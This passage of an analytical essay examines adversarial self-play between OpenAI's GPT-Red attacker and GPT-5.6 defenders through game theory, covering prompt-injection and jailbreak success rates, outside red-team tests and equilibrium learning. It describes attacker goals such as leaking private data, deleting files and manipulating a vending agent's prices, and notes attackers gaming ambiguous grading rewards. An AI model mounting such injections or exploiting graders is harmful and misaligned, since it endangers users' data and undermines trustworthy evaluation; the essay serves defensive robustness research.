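1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data or delete files.
2. It also picks the place where the attacker may write, typically the result of one tool call. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original contents of that place.
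3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of tries.
4. The attacker submits a final version, which earns nothing if automatic checks find that it breaks the rules of the scenario.
5. The defender reads the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. Both models learn from their rewards.

After an attempt, the attacker sometimes sees everything the defender did. It never sees the defender's weights, but it often also gets the log-likelihood of each token, which measures how probable those weights made that piece of text. This could help the attacker recognize a failed attack that came close to working.

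OpenAI compared two ways for an attacker with no special training to use the same number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised one attack in response to the defender's replies than when it made independent attempts, especially when it had many queries.

The rewards are often not zero-sum, because the defender also has to finish the user's task. They are closer to zero-sum in *direct* prompt injection and jailbreak rounds. In direct prompt injection, a message from the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and the attacker's and defender's rewards are often symmetric. In jailbreak rounds, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

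Some of the rewards are also slightly wrong. In one task, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation. OpenAI writes that its attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. An attacker that does this is rational given its reward, but the defender learns little about security from it.

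### Do many defenders call for Theorem B?

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against a population of defenders with different strengths, the attacker gains by finding the weaknesses of the one it faces. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well, so the attacker had learned to tailor some of them to particular defenders.

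Each round involves only one defender, and the others don't affect anyone's reward in that round. If the attacker can tell which defender it faces, it can choose a separate strategy for each. The game then splits into two-player games, and Theorem A applies to each one. Theorem B, which requires a common prior and common knowledge of conjectures, would apply if each defender counted as a separate player in the same game.

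The game would not split if the attacker had to send the same attack to every defender. Suppose two defenders each harden against attack A or B, and the attacker's payoff is the share of defenders it beats with one attack. The attacker is certain that the first defender has hardened against A and the second against B, so it expects the same payoff from either attack. The first defender thinks A is 90% likely, while the second thinks B is 90% likely. All three players are rational, and they can all know this, the payoffs and each other's conjectures. But the defenders' conjectures can't both be the attacker's mixed strategy, so the conjectures don't define an equilibrium. Theorem B's extra conditions rule out this kind of disagreement.

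GPT-Red is closer to the case where the game splits into attacker-defender pairs, because it can query its defender before attacking. The split is imperfect because one network has to learn all the strategies, so getting better against one defender could make it worse against another. An outside attacker who plants instructions on a web page that many companies' agents will read is closer to the case where a single attack faces many defenders.

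### Does joint training go in circles?

OpenAI studied the dynamics of self-play in smaller, controlled runs on direct prompt injection. The attacker was an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones only later.

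Rises and dips could indicate a cycle like the linear classifier's. To check what the attacker had retained, OpenAI tested saved versions of it against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones. In a cycle, a late attacker would have lost to some early defenders because it had stopped exploiting their weaknesses. The results are good evidence that the attacker was accumulating skills, although they cover only one type of task.

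OpenAI also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model working from a prompt, the same kind of model with the ability to try out its attacks, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Training against the attacker that kept learning produced the fastest improvement on direct injections left out of training, and the most robust defender at the end. But neither frozen model had been trained to attack, so the comparison can't show whether a well-trained attacker has to keep adapting or whether its skill alone would have been enough.

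Attackers that OpenAI trained against a fixed defender did better than self-play attackers against that defender and worse against others. OpenAI gives no figures. If the same training would also produce a better attacker against the defenders from self-play, then the self-play attacker is not a best response to its training partner and the pair is not in equilibrium, as was the case with KataGo's self-play.

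### GPT-5.6 learned from a finished attacker

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was never one of the defenders in the self-play. GPT-Red had learned to attack models up to GPT-5.5, and its weights did not change as GPT-5.6 learned to resist it.

Across several releases, this becomes a slow version of alternating best responses. An attacker learns to beat the existing models, the next model learns to resist that attacker, and then OpenAI trains a stronger attacker. OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the research paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying post.

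The linear classifier cycled when it and its attacker alternated complete best responses, but GPT models show no sign of cycling. GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release. One likely reason is that a large language model can learn to resist old and new attacks together, while the linear classifier had to give up its defense against one attack to defend against the next. GPT-Red also trained against several generations of defenders, so its attacks don't all target the latest one.

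### How robust GPT-5.6 became

The table gives results for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, which ran the tests at roughly its high reasoning setting.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| GPT-Red on a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the original challenge | None succeeded |
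| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

The first row covers three kinds of material. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In each domain, such as web search, it left one dataset out of training. It also gave GPT-5.6 no robustness training in one domain, software tasks in which the agent works with files and tools. Grading errors and ambiguous cases keep some scores below 100%, so not every recorded failure is a successful attack. Even so, robustness on unfamiliar material can be as low as about half, far below the nearly perfect scores on familiar attacks.

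In the challenge, held in late 2025, people competed to inject instructions into AI agents. When OpenAI repeated it against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. OpenAI notes that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In the test of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Because this rate is per attempt and the 84% is per scenario, comparing the rates directly overstates the improvement.

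TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more exact figures from an August update. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Indirect injections, which arrive in material that an agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Robustness to indirect attacks therefore didn't improve with model size. Direct injections against Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that these are success rates within OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

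OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for older, fixed attacks. Robustness to attacks delivered through search results and function calls rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for Sol. GPT-5.5 had already reached 100% on simpler attacks through connected services such as email, so that test could no longer show improvement.

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. In a system card test where adaptive attackers tried to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol over several turns, the model did only about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that it was still revising this test, but the result fits the pattern in the academic systems, where training helps least against prompts unlike those the attacker sends during training.

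OpenAI's challenge test left out the additional protections around a released model, so a real attacker with the same skill and access would probably succeed less often. OpenAI still describes robustness as "far from solved".

### What GPT-Red and its defenders know

GPT-Red knows its own goal and usually sees enough of the task to work out the defender's. The defender has to infer the attacker's goal from the attack, and most of its wider training includes no attacker. The two players' payoffs are therefore not mutual knowledge in any obvious sense, although the developer knows both.

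Both sides are only approximately rational. GPT-Red is a better optimizer than a prompted model. OpenAI tested both on ten data-theft scenarios left out of GPT-Red's training and found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. But attackers trained against one fixed defender could still do better than GPT-Red against that defender.

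GPT-Red has unusually good information about what the defender does. If players randomize, Aumann and Brandenburger's Preliminary Observation requires each to know the other's probabilities, and GPT-Red gets some information about the defender's from token likelihoods. The defender has much less information about GPT-Red. It sees the submitted attack but none of the drafts and, like Self-RedTeam's defender, gets no reward for working out what the attacker expected.

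Theorem A would require each side to know the other's conjecture, and GPT-Red may come a little closer to this than the attackers in earlier systems. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6 sometimes identifies the injected text as malicious in its reasoning and dismisses it. An attacker that could read this reasoning would learn what the defender believes about the text. But the defender forms that belief after reading the attack, whereas a conjecture in the theorem is about what the attacker will do. The defender also has no similar way to learn what the attacker believes.

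GPT-5.6's conjecture about GPT-Red is fairly accurate, since it trained on GPT-Red's output and resists it well even when GPT-Red can revise its attacks. But the success rate of under 4% does not measure exploitability. Measuring that would require training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. KataGo's defenses also held against familiar attackers, but they failed against new ones.

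### From GPT-Red to attackers from outside

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lets readers compare the training attacker with outside attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a scaled-up version of the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI then had Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, try 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public competitions.

| Attack success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
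|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect injections, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18, while Gray Swan's fell by a factor of about three. Gray Swan's rate counts success within 15 attempts, but this explains little of the difference. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of only 3.5. Part of the improvement therefore seems specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

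The two tests use different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which should have lowered its figure. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so an attacker who could practice on Astra itself might do better.

Outside tests are becoming a common way to compare developers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But a benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, and outside attackers can use others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that attackers can get past many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting to them.

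Outside attackers may also have different goals and access from GPT-Red. GPT-Red's goals in training included stealing data, running untrusted code and destroying files. An outsider might want an agent to recommend their product, which would be harder to recognize as an attack. GPT-Red may normally write in only one place, such as a single search result, but a determined outsider could control several of the pages an agent reads.

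The number of attempts these attackers will make is just as uncertain. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

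These figures also show why a developer can't calculate the risk from the success rate of one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time. The real success rate was lower than that even after two hundred attempts. Some attacks or scenarios must have been much harder than others, and repeating an attack that is very unlikely to work adds little to the overall chance of success.

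An outsider doesn't necessarily need to know much about the target. GPT-Red was the outsider when it attacked Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. GPT-Red's conjecture about Vendy came entirely from these, and it was accurate enough that the attack developed in the simulation also worked on the real agent. GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and canceled another customer's order.

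### Finding and fixing attacks one by one

How long must a developer go on finding and fixing attacks? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, start with a finite list of N possible attacks. They assume that each round of testing finds any given unfixed attack with probability at least ε, that the developer then fixes it, and that the fix lasts. The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

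N(1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and ε at 1%, this falls below 5% after 986 rounds. A developer can finish sooner if fixing one attack also stops similar ones.

The assumption about discovery is demanding. An attack model that has settled on a narrow class of attacks may have no chance of finding the others, in which case ε is zero for them and the bound is useless. This happened in OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, which is a good reason to want a varied population. The assumption that fixes last can also fail, because later training may undo them.

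The guarantee is weaker when the list of possible attacks is infinite, for example because conversations can always get longer. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, each attack eventually stops working. But there may still be some attack that works at every moment.

### Deterring an attacker whose payoffs are known

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much a developer should spend if the attacker is free to give up. The developer moves first and chooses two rates: m, the rate at which it finds weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, a, to spend on searching. The attacker finds the weakness before the developer with probability ra/(ra + m), where r is how productive its effort is. Its expected payoff is

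(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

where v is what it gains per unit of time while the break-in lasts, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. The attacker's best choice is to make no effort at all exactly when mμ is at least vr/c. Finding weaknesses faster and repairing break-ins faster can therefore substitute for each other. Deterrence isn't always worth its price, and in some cases the developer does better to accept some risk.

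Suppose r and c are 1 and v is 4. If both of the developer's rates are 1, the attacker makes an effort of 1 and succeeds half the time. If both rates are 2, their product is 4 and the attacker gives up.

But suppose the developer has misjudged the attacker, who actually gains 16 per unit of time. Against rates of 2, this attacker makes an effort of 2 and again succeeds half the time, even though the developer invested enough to expect complete deterrence. In the theorem's terms, the attacker is right about the defender because it observes the investment, but the defender is wrong about the attacker's payoff. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and suggest uncertainty about each side's capabilities as a topic for later work.

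### Putting probabilities on the attacker

The statistician David Rios Insua and co-authors have criticized game-theoretic work on adversarial machine learning for assuming that each side's interests and beliefs are common knowledge. In security, attackers have good reasons to hide both. Their alternative is *adversarial risk analysis*, a Bayesian method that advises only one of the players, here the defender:

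1. The defender lists what the attacker might want, be able to do and believe, and gives each possibility a probability.
2. For each possibility, it works out what such an attacker would do in response to each defense.
3. It combines these answers into a probability for each attack, given each defense.
4. It chooses the defense with the highest expected payoff.

For example, suppose that in Majumdar and Chavan's model the developer assigns probability q to facing the attacker who gains 16 and 1 − q to facing the one who gains 4. The developer loses 8 per unit of time while a break-in lasts, and 0.2 for each unit it adds to either rate. Both rates start at 1, and the developer is choosing whether to raise both to 2 or to 4.

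Rates of 2 give the developer a loss of 0.4 and deter only the attacker who gains 4. The other attacker succeeds half the time and keeps access for half a unit of time on average, which adds a loss of 8 × ½ × ½ = 2. The expected total loss is therefore 0.4 + 2q. Rates of 4 give a loss of 1.2 and deter both attackers, so the developer should choose them only if q is above 0.4.

This developer is rational and has a conjecture, but the attacker doesn't need to know either fact. The method also doesn't predict an equilibrium. The developer's choice is the best one given its beliefs, but it may look bad afterwards if the attacker turns out to be the kind the developer thought unlikely.

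Choosing the probabilities is the hard part. An attacker who can't see the defense acts on a guess about it, so the developer needs probabilities for that guess, and perhaps for what the attacker thinks the developer expects. Aumann and Brandenburger's types include such beliefs at every level, but an analyst has to stop at some level. Neither adversarial risk analysis nor adversarial training can assign a probability to a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

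Published test results can help a developer estimate how many attackers will succeed. Based on the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface and no safeguards, a developer that thinks half of all attackers give up after one attempt and the other half make 200 should expect about 48% of attackers to succeed. If it thinks only one in ten makes 200 attempts and the rest give up after one, it should expect about 24%.

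## Reaching equilibrium without shared beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training could still reach an equilibrium without them. Neither side has to know what the other expects if both choose the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, if they agree on which actions are worth considering, or if they adjust to each other over many rounds.

### Playing safe

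If both players of a zero-sum game choose maximin strategies, as in the half-and-half solution of the two-attack game, they are in equilibrium even though neither has thought about the other.

This works even when a zero-sum game has several equilibria. Suppose (d₁, a₁) and (d₂, a₂) are both equilibria. All four strategies are maximin strategies, so (d₁, a₂) is an equilibrium too. The players don't have to agree on an equilibrium, unlike Rowena and Colin in their coordination game.

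To find its maximin strategy, the defender must know its own payoffs and everything the attacker could do. It doesn't need to know the attacker's payoffs, so the strategy guarantees the same minimum payoff even if the attacker has unexpected goals. But if the game isn't zero-sum, as with GPT-Red's rewards, two maximin strategies may not be best responses to each other.

The bigger obstacle is computing the strategy. This is possible for the linear classifier, but nobody knows how to do it for a large image network or for full-size Go. For an agent that reads web pages, nobody can even list the possible attacks.

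Even a player who can compute a maximin strategy may prefer to exploit a weak opponent. Ellsberg raised this objection to maximin play, which he thought suited only a "reluctant duelist", someone forced into the contest who wants to lose as little as possible.

The usual reply is that exploiting an opponent makes a player exploitable. Suppose the attacker uses A 80% of the time, and the defender hardens against A with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. The attack succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6p if the attacker keeps using this mix, and with probability p if it notices and switches to B. Raising p by ten percentage points therefore lowers the attack's success rate by six points in the first case and raises it by ten in the second. The defender should move away from an even split only if it is more than 62.5% sure that the attacker won't adapt.

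That might be reasonable against people who paste old jailbreaks from the internet, but it is unlikely to work against anyone who can probe the model. The Go attackers beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, so a strategy that exploits one opponent can be weak against others.

### What a common prior adds

Aumann and Drèze (2008) showed in *Rational Expectations in Games* that with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, the only payoff a player can expect in a two-player zero-sum game is the game's value.

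The result is about payoffs, but it also restricts beliefs, and not only in the two-attack game. Suppose that a rational attacker expects exactly the value, v. Then no attack gives it more than v against its conjecture about the defender, or it would have chosen that attack. A defender's strategy that holds every attack to v or less is a maximin strategy, so the attacker's conjecture is a maximin strategy. The same reasoning applies to the defender's conjecture, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium even if neither player knows the other's.

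If the two sides have a common prior, they must expect the same average result, because they are averaging over the same distribution. The linear classifier's training fails this check. In the one-feature cycle, the defender expects a loss of 0.995 or 0.955, while the attacker expects 1.035 or 1.075, and no common prior could produce both sets of expectations. More generally, if a defender's training loss is always well below its loss against the next round of attacks, the two sides' beliefs don't come from a common prior.

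### Agreeing on what is plausible

Brandl and Brandt drop the common prior and the mutual knowledge of rationality. They start from a rule that picks out each player's plausible actions, both in the full game and in every *subgame*, meaning the game that remains when players may use only some of their actions. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- **Rationality:** all of a player's plausible actions are best responses to one and the same belief about the opponent.
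- **Inheritance:** plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed from the game.

If only "harden against A" and "use B" were plausible in the two-attack game, we could remove attack A as implausible. By inheritance, hardening against A would still have to be plausible, but it is a mistake when B is the only possible attack. Every other set of plausible actions that leaves one out fails in the same way, so both attacks and both ways of hardening must be plausible.

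The general proof also removes one player's implausible actions at a time. When the defender's implausible actions are removed, the plausible attacks are all best responses to a single belief about plausible defenses. When the attacker's are removed, the plausible defenses are all best responses to a single belief about plausible attacks. Each belief therefore gives probability only to best responses to the other, so the two beliefs form an equilibrium. In a generic game (roughly, one without coincidental ties), the plausible actions are exactly the ones used in that equilibrium. A generic zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so the two conditions determine the plausible actions.

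The result is stronger than rationalizability because it requires a single belief for all plausible actions, while rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. Suppose the attacker has a third option, C, with a payoff of 1.5 against a model hardened against A and −1 against a model hardened against B. The defender's payoffs are the opposite. C is rationalizable because it is the best attack for an attacker who is certain that the model is hardened against A.

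But C isn't plausible. No single belief makes all three attacks best responses, because A and B tie only when the two ways of hardening are equally likely, and C is then worse than both. B and C can tie, but if they were the only plausible attacks, the defender would certainly harden against B, and C would then be the attacker's worst choice. The other combinations that include C also fail.

The result doesn't restrict how often players use their plausible actions. In the two-attack game, an attacker could still use A 99% of the time. The result therefore answers only part of Ellsberg's objection. A player may still depart from the equilibrium probabilities to exploit an opponent, but not by using actions outside the equilibrium.

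The players also still need some shared understanding, because both must accept the same judgments of plausibility and know that these judgments persist in smaller games. No training procedure gives a defender and an attacker anything like this understanding.

Suppose that resisting attack A makes a model slightly less useful, and that A is no longer plausible. If A were removed from the game, a rational defender would stop resisting it, so by inheritance the resistance wasn't plausible in the full game either. This suggests that if a developer drops old attacks from training because they have stopped working, the defense against them will fade.

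### Knowing that the other player will be right

Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players can know in advance that both are rational and will have correct beliefs about each other. A player who knows this can act as if the opponent could see her strategy and respond to it. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is the worst one for her, so she chooses a maximin strategy. If both players do this, they are in equilibrium and their beliefs about each other are correct.

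In other games, the players' assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose two people want to meet, but each prefers a different place. Each assumes that the other will correctly predict her choice and follow, so each goes to her own favorite place. Both are wrong about what the other will do, and they don't meet.

The contradiction arises only on a strong reading of "will be right", where the other person would be right whatever she chose. If both expect to meet at the first place, and each knows the other expects this, they are rational and correct without contradiction. The strong reading fits an attacker who studies the finished model, but the defender has no matching ability to see the attack before fixing its weights.

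(Ismail's introduction also repeats the popular short version of the 1995 theorem.)

### Learning from every past round

Players might learn to play an equilibrium rather than reason their way to it. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as it has in past rounds, and plays a best response to those frequencies. This method uses the opponent's whole history, while alternating best responses use only its latest action.

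The table shows play in the two-attack game, starting from an arbitrary first round. Both players choose at the same time, and an indifferent player repeats its last choice.

| Rounds | Defender hardens against | Attacker uses | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Fails |
| 2–3 | A | B | Succeeds |
| 4–7 | B | B | Fails |
| 8–13 | B | A | Succeeds |
| 14–21 | A | A | Fails |

The players repeat the same cycle, but each stage lasts two rounds longer than the previous one. After 21 rounds, the defender has hardened against A in 11 of them and the attacker has used A in 15. As the game goes on, each stage becomes short compared with the whole history, and both frequencies approach one half. After 9,901 rounds, both splits are 51 to 49 or closer to even.

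Neither player ever learns to predict the other, though. After round 13, the attacker has seen the defender harden against B in ten of 13 rounds and expects this to continue. The defender switches to A in the next round, and the attacker then fails eight times in a row. Foster and Young (2001) point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that average behavior can look like equilibrium to an observer even if no player ever uses an equilibrium strategy.

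### From small regret to equilibrium

A player's *regret* is how much better it would have done, on average per round, by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If both players' regrets are small, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, and the proof is short.

Let u(d, a) be the attacker's payoff, and let U be its average over all rounds. Let d̄ be the mixed strategy that plays each of the defender's past choices as often as the defender did, and let ā be the corresponding mixture of past attacks.

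1. A fixed attack a would have earned an average of u(d̄, a). The attacker's regret is therefore R_A = max over a of u(d̄, a) − U.
2. A fixed defense d would have held the attacker to an average of u(d, ā). The defender's regret is R_D = U − min over d of u(d, ā).
3. Adding these gives

max over a of u(d̄, a) − min over d of u(d, ā) = R_A + R_D

The first term is the most that any attacker could get against the average defender, and the second is the least that the average attacker could get against any defender. The game's value lies between them, so the exploitability of either average strategy is at most R_A + R_D. If the regrets shrink to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

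After 21 rounds of fictitious play, the attacker has succeeded 8 times. It would have succeeded 11 times by always using B, so its regret per round is 3/21. The defender would have allowed only 6 successes by always hardening against A, so its regret per round is 2/21. The two regrets add up to 5/21, or about 0.24, and the average strategies are still not close to equilibrium.

The proof doesn't require players to know anything about each other's payoffs, rationality or beliefs. Some learning algorithms guarantee vanishing regret against any opponent. Freund and Schapire (1996) used one in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* to give a simple proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem and to solve games approximately.

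A one-sided version is even closer to adversarial training. The course notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* consider a learner whose opponent best-responds in every round. Here, the learner is the defender and the opponent is an attacker that finds the best attack on every new model. This attacker does at least as well in each round as any fixed attack would, so its regret is never positive. The exploitability of the average defender is therefore at most the defender's own regret.

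The defender still has to learn with low regret, which alternating best responses don't ensure. In the one-feature linear game, the defender's weight alternates between 3 and −1, and the defender's average loss against the attacks that follow is 1.055. A constant weight of 1 would have had an average loss of 0.995 against the same attacks. The average regret is therefore 0.06, and more rounds don't reduce it.

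The proof also needs a zero-sum game, because it uses U as both players' score. In other games, small regret guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that such a pattern can even consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

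### The averages settle but the players don't

Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a large family of low-regret algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and favors the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty stops it from committing to one action too quickly. In the continuous-time version, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does.

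Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that two such players don't settle down if the game has an equilibrium in which both use all their actions. From almost any starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties. In zero-sum games generally, play can converge only if the equilibrium is unique and in pure strategies.

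In the two-attack game, one common algorithm of this kind never changes the product

p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

where p is the probability of hardening against A and q is the probability of using A. If p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the product is 0.04. Whenever p passes through 0.5, q must be either 0.2 or 0.8. The pair circles the half-and-half equilibrium and never gets closer to it than at the start, although the averages over time converge to it.

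Steps of finite size can make this worse. Suppose each player adjusts its probability by 0.05 times the slope of the attack success rate, the defender to lower the rate and the attacker to raise it. Each joint step increases their distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5%, so the distance doubles in about 140 steps unless a probability reaches 0 or 1 first.

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling results to a large class of games with losses that are neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. It also lists work, mostly on simpler games, in which modified gradient methods converge. Cycling therefore depends on the algorithm, and a developer can choose a different one.

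### Can players learn to predict each other?

Learning correct conjectures would help the players' actual strategies, and not just their averages, reach equilibrium. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this happens when the same players meet repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs, best-responds to its beliefs about the opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, which Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", they eventually predict each other accurately and play an equilibrium of the repeated game.

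The defender can learn the attacker's actual strategy even if it initially gives that strategy a small probability. Suppose the defender is 99% sure that the attacker chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin every round, and gives a 1% probability to the attacker alternating between them. If the attacker does alternate, the defender is over 99% sure of this after 14 rounds.

But a rational attacker would then stop alternating, because the defender has learned to block every attack. If the attacker planned from the start to stop, its actual strategy was neither of the two the defender considered, so the defender's beliefs lacked a grain of truth.

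*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose each player can learn to predict any strategy up to some limit of complexity, such as any strategy that remembers only the last ten rounds. Making good use of those predictions takes a strategy more complex than the limit. In repeated matching pennies, which has the same structure as the two-attack game, a player's best response is therefore outside the set of strategies that the opponent can learn to predict. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion for a large class of games. If the strategies that players anticipate are learnable and varied enough, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

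Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Players can then rationally learn equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Equilibrium seems harder to learn when opponents gain from surprising each other.

Foster and Young prove an impossibility result that doesn't depend on how players form their beliefs. They take a zero-sum game whose equilibria use every action, add a small random amount to each payoff, and tell each player only their own payoffs. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

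The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the current round. In these games, if both players predict correctly, at least one must be randomizing, and a rational player randomizes only if it expects its options to be equally valuable. Suppose a successful attack with A is worth 1.03 to the attacker and one with B is worth 1. The attacker is indifferent only if it predicts that the defender hardens against A with probability 103/203. After any given history the attacker makes one prediction, and the probability that randomly drawn payoffs make it indifferent under that prediction is zero. Foster and Young extend the result to patient players with a much longer proof.

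Some of these limits do not apply to adversarial training. Foster and Young's players learn only from each other's actions, whereas an attacker with a copy of the model can compute how it will respond. Foster and Young also assume that players optimize exactly, while a language model usually gives some probability to several answers even when one is slightly better.

The defender has less assurance of learning to predict its opponent. Nachbar notes that for any rule that predicts the next action, some opponent always does the opposite of what the rule considers likely. With two actions, the rule's probability is then wrong by at least one half every time. In most games, an opponent would behave this way only by an odd coincidence, but an attacker who can run the defender's prediction rule could do so deliberately.

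### What changes with neural networks

The regret bound requires less of the players than any other route to equilibrium, but it applies to an average of all the models produced in training. A developer can implement this average by saving every model and drawing one at random for each request. The proof then holds unchanged, but the developer has to keep all those models available. Alternatively, the developer can average the models' weights. This works if the loss is convex in the weights, because the averaged model's loss is then at most the average loss.

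Neural networks have non-convex losses, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce one that performs much worse. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are both 1 or both −1. Averaging these two sets of weights makes both weights 0, so the network always returns 0.

Approximate optimization can also make measured regret too low. Regret compares a player's results with the best alternative in hindsight, but nobody can find that alternative for a large network, so developers can measure regret only against the alternatives their search finds. Two copies of KataGo each win half their games against each other, and self-play may find nothing better. The ring attacker won 97% of its games, so each copy's true regret was at least 47 percentage points. The bound would have been correct with the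 true regrets, but the measured ones could have made the program look almost unexploitable.

Developers also usually release one model, typically the last or the one that scored best in tests. In the two-attack game, after 9,901 rounds of fictitious play, drawing at random from the defender's past models limits any attacker to a success rate of about 51%, but an attacker who has seen the latest model beats it every time. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the game has no pure equilibrium.

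Equilibrium is easier to reach in the one-feature linear game. Suppose the defender trains on a pool of all past attacks, while the attacker still responds only to the latest model. The defender's best weight is then 100 times the feature's average over the pool. Each new attack pushes that average back towards zero, but has less effect as the pool grows. After 100 rounds, the weight is within 0.03 of its equilibrium value of zero, so the developer can safely release the last model. A single model can be enough because the game has a pure equilibrium and because regularization makes the defender's best response change gradually as the pool changes. With deep networks, the game may have no pure equilibrium, and the defender's best response may change abruptly.
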